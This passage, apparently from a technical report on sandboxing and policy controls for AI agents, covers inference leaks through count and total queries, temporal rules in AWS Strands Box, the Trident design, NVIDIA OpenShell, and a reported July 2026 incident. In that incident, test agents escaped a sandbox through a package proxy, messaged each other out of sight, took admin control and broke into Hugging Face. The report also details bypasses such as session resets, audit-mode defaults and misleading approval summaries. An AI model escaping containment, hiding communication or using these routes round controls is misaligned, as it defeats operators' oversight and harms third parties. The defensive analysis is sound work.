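In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that had never entered its context. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the domain's usual address format, and it sometimes included the address in an explanation of why it wouldn't disclose it.

In another trial, the proxy hid the email field but still let the agent filter records by it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got a count of two. It then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got a count of one for each. The logs recorded no trace failure because no protected value had passed through the proxy. The owner's ceiling held in all five trials because it limits each call, not what an agent can infer from the results.

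The real ServiceNow had a similar flaw. *Count(er) Strike* (2025), by the data-security company Varonis, describes how a user without permission to see any records in a table could still see how many matched a filter. The user could ask how many descriptions started with "a", then with "ab", and so on, until the counts revealed the whole text. A ten-letter password in lower case would take at most 260 queries. In some companies' systems, anyone could register an account and do this. Varonis knew of no attacks before ServiceNow issued an update in May 2025.

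ServiceNow now lets administrators block filters such as "starts with" and "contains" while allowing exact matches. This stops users from working out a value letter by letter. But an agent could still confirm a guess, such as an email address based on a name, with a single exact-match query.

Totals can leak data as well. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region, North, with a single taxpayer. An attacker asks an agent for the total tax in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North. The difference is the North taxpayer's tax, although neither query mentions an individual.

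Wang and colleagues tried 25 attacks of this kind, in which the attacker chose each query. The attacks succeeded 8% to 44% of the time on four open-source data-analysis agents, 12% of the time on Google's BigQuery agent, and never on Databricks' agent. When the attacker stated only a goal and let the agent plan the queries, the success rates were 20% to 40% on the open-source agents, 12% on Google's agent, and 4% on Databricks' agent.

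Millstone and colleagues suggest several defences, including rounded counts, a minimum group size and a limit on related queries, but they didn't test any of them. Banning all filters on hidden fields could break the owner's own rules, which may use those fields to decide which records to return. A minimum group size wouldn't block the queries in the tax example, because both totals cover many people. To catch them, the proxy would have to compare the second query with the first, which requires rules that take earlier calls into account.

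## AWS Strands Box: rules that depend on earlier actions

A harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted calls. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, argued for placing rules at the edge of a box around the agent, where no prompt can bypass them. His example was a Cedar policy that permits refunds under $500, which would still let an agent issue a $499 refund twenty times. Similarly, an agent may have good reason to read a customer's file and to contact a website, but contacting the website right after reading the file could leak the customer's data.

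AWS released Strands Box, a sandbox designed for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, in October 2026. According to Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit*, it runs existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. It records what the agent does, and its rules can refer to that record. Box is still a preview. It first ran only on Macs with Apple chips, and Strands Agents has since added Linux support.

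### Four exits and one history

On a Mac, Box uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS through which the kernel limits what a process can reach. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, describes four checkpoints through which the agent can act on anything outside those limits:

- a shell interpreter, which runs its commands
- a Python interpreter, which runs its code
- a broker, which passes its tool calls to MCP servers
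- a gateway, which passes on its network traffic

Each checkpoint queries the same policy engine before allowing an action, and the engine denies any action that no rule permits. All four checkpoints also write to one event history. If each kept a separate history, an agent could read a file with a shell command and upload it from Python, and neither history would contain both steps.

Box's interpreters also help with chained commands such as `git status ; git push`, which get past the AI SDK's sample code. In Box, the program that checks the command also runs it, so this line should produce two program launches, and the engine can refuse the second.

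The network gateway holds the real API keys. The agent has only placeholders, which the gateway replaces with the real keys in outgoing requests, so an agent that prints its own settings reveals only placeholders.

### Three Slack posts in ten minutes

The rules are written in Dogwood, a language that AWS built on Cedar and open-sourced in the summer of 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains how it works. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and a forbid still overrides a permit. Dogwood adds conditions that begin with `when temporal`. Before each decision, the interpreter evaluates these conditions against the event history and adds the results to the request's context, and Cedar then decides as usual.

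Four operators cover the common cases. `formerly` tests whether something happened within a given period, and `count_within` counts how often it happened. `count_distinct_within` counts different values, such as the number of customers whose files the agent has opened. `sum_within` adds up amounts.

In AWS's walkthrough of Box, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to the chat service Slack three times in ten minutes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, which covers Dogwood on AgentCore, has a similar limit for bank transfers. It uses the longer notation behind `count_within`. Adapted to Slack, the rule is:

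```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Slack___post",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    exists (posts: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 10m (
                AgentCore::Action::"Slack___post"::request{
                    eventResource: resource
                } && tp(t)))) == posts
        && posts > 3
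};
```

The expression counts requests to post in the last ten minutes, including the current one. A separate permit rule allows posting, and this forbid rule overrides it when the count exceeds three.

| Time | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | posted |
| 10:02 | 2 | posted |
| 10:05 | 3 | posted |
| 10:07 | 4 | refused |
| 10:11 | 3 | posted |

In Box, the agent receives an HTTP 403 error that names the rule, so it can wait instead of looking for another way to post. By 10:11, the first post is more than ten minutes old and no longer counts. The refused attempt at 10:07 doesn't count either, because AgentCore records a refused call as an error, not a request. If refused attempts counted, an agent that retried every minute would lock itself out for as long as it kept trying.

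### Requests and responses

AgentCore records a request when it authorises a call and a response when the tool finishes successfully. A rule that refers to the wrong record can fail. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero because no transfer has finished, so the engine allows all three. If the rule adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the engine refuses the third transfer.

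A drawback of counting requests is that a transfer the engine authorises but the bank rejects still uses up part of the limit.

When one action has to come before another, the rule usually has to check the first action's response, because an action can start and then fail. Strands Agents gives the example of a rule that forbids `git push` unless `npm test` finished without an error in the past hour. An agent can still edit the code after the tests pass and push the untested version, or weaken the tests until they pass. The rule also checks whether the first argument is "push", so `git -C shop push`, which names a folder first, would apparently get through.

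One of AWS's example rules has the parallel-call problem. It is meant to allow one transfer per approval, and it permits a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the last approval. If an agent sends two transfers at once after one approval, neither has finished, so the rule would probably permit both. Checking for requested transfers instead of finished ones wouldn't fix this, because the rule would count each transfer's own request and block it.

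### No outbound requests after reading customer data

Another rule that Zorz describes blocks outbound web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data directory. Suppose the shop's agent checks a parcel on the carrier's website, which the rule allows, and then opens a customer's file. Following an instruction hidden in the file, it tries to upload the file to the attacker's account on a code-hosting service that the shop allows. The engine blocks the upload because the agent has already read the file. It would do so even if the agent had first encoded the file, which would hide email addresses and similar patterns from a filter that searches for them.

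The rule works on encoded data because it doesn't depend on the content of the request. For the same reason, it blocks the agent from checking the carrier's website again at 10:05. Unless the language model runs on the same machine, the agent has to send each step of the conversation to the model's provider. The rule therefore presumably needs an exception for that address, and data could leak through any exception.

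The rule's author also has to cover every route by which data can leave. If the rule blocks only web requests, the agent may still be able to post the file through a chat tool behind the broker. On AgentCore, each condition needs a time window of at most 24 hours. When the window ends, the agent can make requests again, even if it has kept a copy of the data.

### What the history has to contain

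If an event is missing from the history, the engine decides as though it never happened. This is safe for the rule about tests, because the agent can't push, but it lets the upload through under the rule about customer data.

Box has a known gap of this kind. Its configuration file, `box.toml`, can grant the agent direct access to files. The operating system enforces the limits of that access, but the policy engine doesn't check reads and writes within those limits, and the history doesn't record them. If the shop lists its customer-data directory there, the agent can read a file and upload it without triggering the rule or an error. To prevent this, the shop has to leave the directory off the list so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

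The gap also makes the rule about tests harder to fix. A stricter rule could forbid a push if the agent has changed any file since the tests passed, but the history doesn't contain those changes if the agent has direct access to the project's files. *Tether* (2026), a research system with a similar purpose, tracks processes, open files and network calls and infers the agent's actions from them.

The agent must not be able to alter the history or start a new one. Dogwood's developers say anyone who runs the language needs, among other things, trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. The history also needs data protection, since it can contain the arguments of every tool call.

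AgentCore customers have to handle one of these problems themselves. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the calling program chooses the session ID and that a new ID starts an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on calls is not a security control against a determined caller. The shop could have its own application set the ID where the agent can't change it. A limit per customer that lasts across sessions would still need the payment records, as it does in Rego.

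When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the engine's active sessions because their histories may not fit the new rules. The next request in each session fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. Even a routine edit therefore lifts every restriction that depended on earlier actions. An agent that had used up its refund limit can issue refunds again, and one that was blocked from sending requests because it had read customer data can send them again.

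### More code to trust

Box's trusted computing base, meaning all the code that has to work correctly for its protections to hold, includes the operating system, two interpreters, a tool broker and software that intercepts network protocols. Brooker, quoted by Zorz, acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs" and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. For example, if the shell interpreter misread a quotation mark, it might send the engine a harmless command to check and then run a different one.

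AWS wrote these parts in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested them with many random inputs. Rust doesn't prevent logic errors such as the misread quotation mark. A sandbox with no network access and no interpreters needs much less trusted code, but it can't make permission to push depend on whether the tests have passed. Box is a reasonable choice for agents that need broad access. For an agent that only processes a few files offline, the extra code adds risk for little benefit.

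Dogwood also gives up Cedar's main advantage, the ability to prove that an edited rule allows no more than the old one, because Cedar Analysis can't handle temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this limitation is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. NVIDIA may also have to choose between these proofs and temporal rules. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives both exact policy comparison and a path to temporal policies as reasons for adopting Cedar in NVIDIA's own sandbox.

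Dogwood's temporal rules are hard to read, as Brooker concedes, so losing the analysis matters more. He suggests letting coding agents write the rules, which he thinks they do well. But in the AutoCedar experiment, models wrote far more correct policies when a solver checked their drafts, and a solver can't check Dogwood's temporal rules.

### Trident: a policy that changes as the task proceeds

The customer-data rule treats everything the agent does after reading a file as suspect. *Trident* (2026), a research design, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

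It splits the agent's work among three language models. A planner proposes tool calls but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that can't call tools. A third model writes the policy for the task, using only the user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool descriptions. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

The policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. Each state allows certain tool calls, and a call can move the machine to another state. The automaton can also save values, such as an email's sender, and check later calls against them.

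In the main example, a user's manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email with an invoice, and the user asks the agent to deal with it:

1. At first, the policy allows the agent to read Jane's email and reply to her, but not to pay anyone.
2. The planner asks whether the email contains an invoice. The second model reads the email and answers yes.
3. The agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records. The monitor takes the account number from there and adds a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to that account.
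4. The agent pays, which uses up the rule. The monitor would refuse a second payment.

If an attacker adds "our bank details have changed" to the email, the payment still goes to the account on file. No trusted record contains the right amount, so the attacker could still inflate the invoice, but only up to the $5,000 cap.

The monitor also limits how much the planner can learn from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among four options counts as two. Answers count against a budget β. Signals such as failed queries and refused calls count against a second budget σ. If the trusted inputs and the models' randomness stay fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions, or eight if the budgets total three bits. The researchers proved this limit in Lean for a model of the system.

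The formula limits the number of possible outcomes but not the harm each can do. That number doubles with every bit, so a budget large enough for a long task would permit a vast number of sequences. The administrator's rules limit the harm, because every call has to satisfy them.

The researchers tested Trident with four models on ReplanInject, their own set of 45 tasks in which the agent has to read untrusted data. Under attack, the agent with Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model. On average, this was more than with any other defence they tested. When a person could approve or reject calls outside the task's policy, none of the attacks succeeded.

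These are good results for tasks that an agent can't plan in advance, but the researchers designed the benchmark around the kind of task Trident is meant to handle, and at least a quarter of the tasks remained unfinished. Trident also requires developers to rebuild the agent around its three models, whereas Box can run an existing agent. No policy helps much with a request such as "do what Jane's email says", because the user has given the monitor no way to distinguish Jane's wishes from an attacker's.

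### What history adds for the six test actions

Some of Box's advantage over a tool gateway comes from having a checkpoint at each exit, which would help even if every rule applied to one action at a time. The table separates this from the effect of rules that depend on earlier actions. It covers the case where the shop has written suitable rules and has not granted direct access to customer files.

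| Test action | Rules on single actions | What history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above the limit | Stop one refund of $5,000 | A running total also stops many small refunds |
| Record outside the task | Stop it if the application supplies the right customer number | A rule can limit the agent to one customer's file without that number |
| Data to an unlisted host | Stop it at the network gateway | Nothing |
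| Data to a listed host | Miss it if they check only the host | A rule can stop it once the agent has read customer data |
| Shell command outside the tool gateway | Can stop it at the shell interpreter | A rule can allow the command only after a required step |
| Flaw in a permitted service | Usually miss it | Little, unless an earlier action has already closed that exit |

The same rules can block legitimate work, especially when an agent handles many cases in one session. A rule that lets the agent open only one customer's file stops it at the second complaint. A $200 limit on total refunds may be reached after a few legitimate ones. The shop could count refunds separately for each order, but an attacker could then spread the money over several orders. It's better to start a new session and a new conversation for each complaint, as long as the shop's application makes the switch and the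 agent can't.

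## NVIDIA OpenShell: Rego rules inside a sandbox

NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software for running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a sandbox. Its layout is similar to that of Strands Box, which puts its own policy engine at the exits of a sandbox, but OpenShell uses OPA for network decisions and leaves control of files and system calls to the Linux kernel.

The operator writes one YAML file that lists the files an agent may open, the account it runs under, and the network destinations each program may contact. OpenShell supplies the Rego rules, which use the network section of that file as their data. The operator therefore can't write a faulty `allow if not deny` rule, but can still weaken a control by leaving out a setting.

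NVIDIA (2026) divides OpenShell into four components:

- The **sandbox** confines the agent and every program it starts.
- The **supervisor** checks outbound requests and holds the real credentials.
- The **gateway** creates sandboxes and distributes their policies. Unlike a tool gateway, it doesn't carry the agent's tool calls.
- The **policy prover** checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling that the organisation has set.

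In the spring of 2026, the proxy that checks network traffic ran inside the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. The supervisor, which contains the proxy, now runs separately, so taking over the sandbox no longer gives an agent control of the proxy.

### The layers

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the controls and their defaults. The main ones are:

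| Layer | What it stops | What enforces it | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer network fence | Connections that avoid the proxy | Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a virtual machine | Not through the policy file |
| Network rules | Connections and requests outside the policy | The supervisor's proxy, using OPA | Yes |
| Landlock | Access to files outside the listed paths | The Linux kernel | No |
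| Seccomp | System calls that could help a program escape or spy on others | The Linux kernel | No |
| Placeholder credentials | Theft of real keys | The supervisor's proxy | Yes |

OpenShell isolates the agent from the network differently depending on where the sandbox runs. With Docker or Podman, the agent's container has no network, only a private local socket that connects to the supervisor. A virtual machine has no network device and uses a similar private channel. On Kubernetes, a set of rules called a NetworkPolicy blocks all traffic except the control channel. Many sandboxes set environment variables that direct programs to a proxy, but a program can ignore them. In OpenShell, a program that ignores these variables cannot reach the network by another route.

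Landlock is a kernel feature that restricts which files a process can open. By default, the agent can read system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc`, and can write only to its working directory and `/tmp`. The operator has to list any other path in the policy. If the policy leaves out the directory that holds a developer's SSH keys, neither the agent nor a script it writes can read the keys there.

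OpenShell uses a seccomp filter to block certain system calls, including those that mount file systems, inspect another process's memory or load code into the kernel. The operator can't switch the filter off. The agent also runs without administrator rights, and OpenShell rejects any policy that would grant them.

As in Strands Box, the agent has only placeholders for its credentials. The supervisor inserts a real key only in requests to the hosts, ports and paths listed in the key's profile. The agent can still use the key for any request the rules allow, so placeholders protect the key against theft but not misuse.

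The operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one to change the file or process settings, so these can't be adjusted for each task within the same sandbox. For example, if the shop keeps each customer's records in a separate directory and wants the agent to open only the one relevant to the current complaint, it needs a new sandbox for every complaint.

### The path of one request

Suppose the shop's agent runs `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, to read an issue through GitHub's API. The request passes through these steps:

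1. The sandbox intercepts the connection attempt and sends it to the supervisor.
2. OPA compares the host, the port and the calling program with the policy. If no entry matches all three, the proxy refuses the connection.
3. The supervisor looks up the host's IP address and checks that too.
4. The proxy decrypts the traffic, using a certificate authority that OpenShell created for this sandbox, and checks that the host named in the request matches the destination.
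5. If the entry has request rules, the proxy compares the request with them.
6. If the request contains a placeholder and the key's profile covers this address, the proxy inserts the real key. It then forwards the request.

OpenShell identifies the calling program by its executable file, not by the command line, which a program can falsify. The first time it sees an executable, it records the file's SHA-256 hash. If the hash later changes, OpenShell refuses the connection.

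This check distinguishes between programs better than it distinguishes between good and bad uses of the same program. An entry can match either the program that opens the connection or one that started it, directly or indirectly, so if the policy lists Claude Code's executable, a script that Claude Code starts can connect to the same destination. If the policy lists Node.js, which runs JavaScript, any JavaScript that the agent writes can connect too.

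The address check guards against permitted names that point to dangerous addresses. An attacker who controls a site under a permitted wildcard could point its name at a database inside the shop's network. The proxy therefore blocks private addresses for wildcard entries unless the operator has listed the address range. It accepts a private address for a host that the policy names exactly, so that agents can use internal services. It always blocks 169.254.169.254, the address at which many cloud machines can obtain credentials.

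The host comparison in step 4 guards against domain fronting, in which a program connects to a permitted site but names a different one inside the encrypted request. Docker warns that this technique may get past the filter in its agent sandbox. OpenShell's comparison should catch simple cases, unless the operator has turned off decryption for that destination.

### Reading from GitHub without writing

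The shop wants its agent to read issues on GitHub but not publish anything. An operator might start with a connection-level rule:

```yaml
network_policies:
  code_hosting:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The agent can now read issues. It can also follow an instruction hidden in a complaint and upload customer records to the attacker's repository, because the upload uses the same host, port and program as reading issues. The placeholders don't prevent this, since the attacker can include their own GitHub token in the instruction.

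To separate reading from writing, the operator adds request-level rules to the endpoint:

```yaml
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
```

`protocol: rest` makes the proxy check each HTTP request against the rules. `access: read-only` allows the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which normally only read data. `enforcement: enforce` makes the proxy block all other requests. Without that last line, OpenShell uses "audit" mode, in which the proxy logs violations but still forwards the requests.

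| Request to `api.github.com` | Host and port only | Read-only, audit | Read-only, enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue (GET) | passes | passes | passes |
| Upload a file (PUT) | passes | passes and leaves a log entry | refused |
| Delete a repository (DELETE) | passes | passes and leaves a log entry | refused |
| Read an address that has customer data in it (GET) | passes | passes | passes |

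When the proxy refuses a request, the agent receives an HTTP 403 error that describes the violation. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* presents a similar example and applies the rule without restarting the sandbox.

The last row of the table shows a limit of read-only access. A GET request can carry data in its URL. GitHub wouldn't show that URL to the attacker, but the owner of a smaller site on the allowlist could find the data in the site's logs.

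HTTP methods are also only a rough guide to what a request does. Git downloads code with a POST request, so the `read-only` setting would block `git clone`. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* shows the narrower rules needed, which allow POST only for paths ending in `git-upload-pack`. In GraphQL, a query language that GitHub supports, reads and writes are usually POST requests to the same path and differ only in the body. OpenShell has a separate `graphql` setting that can allow queries and refuse an operation such as `deleteRepository`.

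If the agent has to publish to the shop's own repository, a path rule can allow uploads there and nowhere else, whereas an allowlist of hosts can't distinguish the shop's repository from the attacker's. But a path rule works only if the proxy interprets each path exactly as the server does. A vulnerability published in August 2026 and rated 8.5 out of 10 let requests with specially written paths get past OpenShell's REST rules, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026).

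### Settings that weaken a written rule

OpenShell denies connections by default, but it allows requests by default once the operator has listed a host. If the operator leaves out `protocol` for that host, the agent can use any method and path on it.

The audit default has the same effect and is easier to miss, because the file looks restrictive. NVIDIA recommends using audit mode as a trial period, like the AI SDK's shadow mode, and then switching to enforce. If nobody remembers to switch, the policy stays in audit mode.

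The longest example in NVIDIA's May 2026 schema reference gives an agent access to GitHub and to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Both entries say `access: read-only`, but only the GitHub entry says `enforcement: enforce`. Under the documented default, if an agent used the npm entry to publish a package, the proxy would log the action but not block it.

A third setting, `tls: skip`, turns off decryption for one destination, so the proxy can't inspect requests or insert keys there. Some services need this setting because they require the client's own certificate.

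On Kubernetes, the network isolation depends on a network plugin that OpenShell doesn't supply. A NetworkPolicy only describes the permitted traffic, and the plugin has to enforce it. If the plugin ignores such policies, the NetworkPolicy still exists in the cluster but blocks nothing. NVIDIA tells operators to verify enforcement, which they could do by attempting a direct connection from a test container that the policy covers.

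Operator approvals widen the policy over time. When an agent tries to contact a destination the policy doesn't list, OpenShell blocks the attempt and shows it to the operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the destination to the running policy, where it stays until someone removes it or destroys the sandbox. An operator who means to allow one download at 10:00 therefore also allows the same program to contact that host at 16:00. By then, the agent may have read a customer's file.

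OpenShell can draft the new rule from the blocked request, or the agent can propose one with a summary of its purpose. NVIDIA advises preferring a rule that allows one method and the smallest safe path. When OpenShell has no sample of the request, its draft covers only the host and port, so approving it gives the agent every method. A manipulated agent could write a harmless-sounding summary for a dangerous rule. The operator should judge the rule by its host, method and path, but people who approve most prompts, as the users of one coding agent did, may read only the summary.

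### What fails closed

OpenShell is stricter about faults in its own system. It refuses a connection if it can't identify the calling program or finds conflicting evidence. It won't start an agent that would run with administrator rights. It rejects with an error any policy that makes the whole file system writable or permits an address range that includes the always-blocked addresses. Endpoints that use a stored credential reject uninspected traffic unless the operator explicitly allows it.

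The file controls used to be more lenient. In the May 2026 reference, Landlock defaulted to `best_effort`, so OpenShell issued a warning and ran the agent without file restrictions if the kernel didn't support them. OpenShell now applies a mandatory minimum that hides its own private files, and it won't start if the kernel can't enforce this minimum. The kernel's version of Landlock must also be recent enough to stop a program without write permission from emptying a file.

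But `best_effort` is still the default for paths the operator lists. If OpenShell can't apply one of those restrictions, it logs a serious finding and may start the agent anyway, which could expose other files in the sandbox. The stricter `hard_requirement` setting stops the launch. It is better for an agent that works near customer data, because a failed launch is easier to notice than a log entry.

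Anyone who controls the gateway can change the network policies, so the gateway also needs protection. From version 0.1.6, released in October 2026, a gateway will not start unless authentication is configured, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

In the design NVIDIA documented in June 2026, a supervisor that can't fetch new settings from the gateway keeps the last ones that worked. Agents can therefore keep working through a short outage, but if the operator removes a destination during that time, agents can still contact it until the connection returns. OPA servers have the same problem when they keep using an old bundle.

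### Why the fence must hold

OPA evaluates only the connections that reach the supervisor. If a program in the sandbox could connect to GitHub without going through the supervisor, the read-only rule would have no effect. The Rego rules therefore depend on the fence and the sandbox's interception of network calls for complete mediation.

OpenShell has two barriers here. A Kubernetes cluster with an unsuitable plugin lacks the outer one, but seccomp filters still force network calls through the supervisor. A single flaw in the sandbox software could then be enough to give the agent open internet access.

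Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) records a vulnerability in OpenShell versions up to 0.0.33 that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. NVIDIA published the vulnerability in August 2026 with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The file, process and network rules would not directly limit a program that had escaped.

Containers add a risk because they share the host's kernel, which enforces both Landlock and seccomp. Kubernetes can map the container's administrator account to an ordinary account on the host, so a program that escapes has fewer rights. OpenShell supports this mapping but leaves it off by default, and NVIDIA hasn't verified that it works with the plugin that gives containers access to GPUs.

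NVIDIA also sells monitoring that runs on separate hardware, so a flaw in the host's kernel shouldn't disable it. The monitoring can cut off an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports that NVIDIA said the combined platform could have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but NVIDIA was judging its own product after the event.

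In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers nested layers with monitoring throughout to a single sandbox. The OpenShell vulnerabilities support this view, provided the layers don't all depend on the same component.

### One file for several layers

Keeping the file, process and network rules together lets a team review a change in one place and give many agents the same starting point. A reviewer can also more easily notice that an agent is allowed to both read a directory of customer records and contact an outside service.

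The disadvantage is that a mistake in one layer can weaken another. Suppose an operator changes the file rules to make `/usr` writable so that an agent can install a package. If the image's file permissions also allow it, the agent can then replace `curl`, which the network rules trust. If `curl` has already made a connection, OpenShell has recorded its digest and will detect the replacement. Otherwise, OpenShell would presumably record the replacement's digest and accept it from then on. Making `/etc` writable could likewise let the agent change how its programs look up addresses or which certificates they trust.

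Layers also don't correct a wrong idea of what the agent needs. An operator who wrongly believes that the agent has to upload files to a storage service may list the host, permit uploads, attach a credential and open the source directory. Every layer then works as configured and permits the leak. If a team uses the policy file as a template, each new sandbox has the same mistake.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* presents the policy prover as a check on such changes. The prover compares a policy, including any access that attached credentials add, with boundaries the organisation has defined. Like Cedar Analysis, it gives a counterexample if the policy fails. The check is most useful if someone other than the policy's author writes the boundaries. But a proof about the policy doesn't show whether a Kubernetes plugin enforces the network isolation or whether the proxy has a bug.

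Docker separates the two roles differently. When an organisation's policy is active in Docker's sandbox, the rules developers set on their own machines have no effect, as Docker's *Local policy* explains. This stops developers from widening access by mistake, but it also disables their local deny rules. A developer who relied on one to protect a sensitive project would have to ask for it in the central policy.

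### Network isolation, process isolation and both together

The table compares three set-ups on the six test actions. Network isolation alone means a list of permitted hosts and ports. Process isolation alone means Landlock and seccomp with an open network. The last column is OpenShell with a working fence and request rules in enforce mode.

| Test action | Network isolation alone | Process isolation alone | OpenShell with both |
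|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above the limit | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it when the amount is in the body of a REST request |
| Record outside the task | Misses it | Stops it only for local files outside the listed paths | Can also restrict which records the agent requests, if the path identifies the customer |
| Data to an unlisted host | Stops it | Misses it, but can keep some files out of reach | Stops it |
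| Data to a listed host | Misses it | Misses it, with the same exception | Stops uploads if the host is read-only or the rules name the permitted repository |
| Shell command outside the tool gateway | Limits where the command can send data | Limits which files and processes it can affect | Limits both, but still lets the command run |
| Flaw in a permitted service | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the harmful request fits the rules |

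Isolation is most effective against code whose actions don't appear in any tool call. Roy and Narang's *AI Agent Governance* describes an incident in July 2026 in which a researcher intercepted the traffic of Grok Build, a coding agent. While the agent worked on a task, the program running it was uploading the whole repository to cloud storage in the background. About 5.1 GiB had left the machine when the capture stopped. The upload included files that the user had told the model not to read.

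A Rego or Cedar policy at a tool gateway would have missed this, because the model never issued a request for the upload. An egress allowlist would have stopped it if the program contacted an unlisted storage service directly. If the data first went to the same host as the model's API, a connection-level rule would have let it through. Request-level rules could then help only if uploads and ordinary model requests used different paths. Roy and Narang also point out that a network policy can't establish what a recipient does with data after receiving it.

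OpenShell's REST rules cover methods, paths and query parameters, so they can't separate a $50 refund from a $5,000 one if the amount is in the request body. They also can't take the purpose of a request into account. If a permitted service has a flaw, an agent can exploit it through requests that the rules were meant to allow, as happened in the escape at the centre of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

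A tool gateway can fill the first gap, and OpenShell can stop the agent from bypassing the gateway. The shop would put the refund tool behind the gateway, list the gateway in OpenShell's policy, and leave out the payment service. The agent's shell then can't contact the payment service directly, so a refund has to go through the gateway, where the $200 limit applies. Microsoft proposes a similar setup for its own toolkit, with tool policies determining which actions an agent may take and OpenShell restricting which endpoints it can reach.

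Running both the sandbox and the gateway means maintaining two sets of rules, and changing a tool may require updating both. According to LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), the cost and management effort of NVIDIA's full enterprise design currently look substantial. An agent that only edits code in one repository may need little more than the sandbox, with a few allowed hosts and enforced request rules. An agent that can spend money also needs the gateway, because OpenShell's REST rules cannot limit an amount in the body of a request.

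## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox could reach an internal store of software packages, and the agents exploited flaws in that store to use its internet connection. The escape is a real case of the sixth test action, misuse of a flaw in a permitted service.

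### The intended boundary

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and Python, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. Such tasks often need extra software packages. To keep containers from contacting public package registries, OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which downloads packages from the registries and stores them. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled web cache.

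In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install packages through this proxy. In effect, the environment had an egress allowlist with one entry.

But a package proxy needs a connection to the internet, or to something that has one, to fetch packages it hasn't stored yet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that code in a sandbox gains the reach of any permitted service it can take over. The code may not need to take over the whole service, because a flaw that makes the proxy fetch any address the agent chooses is enough.

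### From the first signs to the July outage

The earliest known sign dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the proxy. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, it attacked the proxy to try to get outside access, but the attack failed. A few days later, other agents that lacked files for their tasks began leaving requests for one another on the proxy, which many runs shared.

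On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the proxy and reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of the forbidden access around that time, but the proxy stayed in service. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the proxy, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages through the proxy and using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

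Heavy use by the agents made the proxy unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage discovered that agents had administrator-level control. The responders took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt proxy running. It had removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable, and restricted the types of request that agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

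### From the escape to disclosure

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online, agents reached the public internet through it again using a different, previously unknown flaw. They were looking for solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the proxy, which the controls allowed it to contact.

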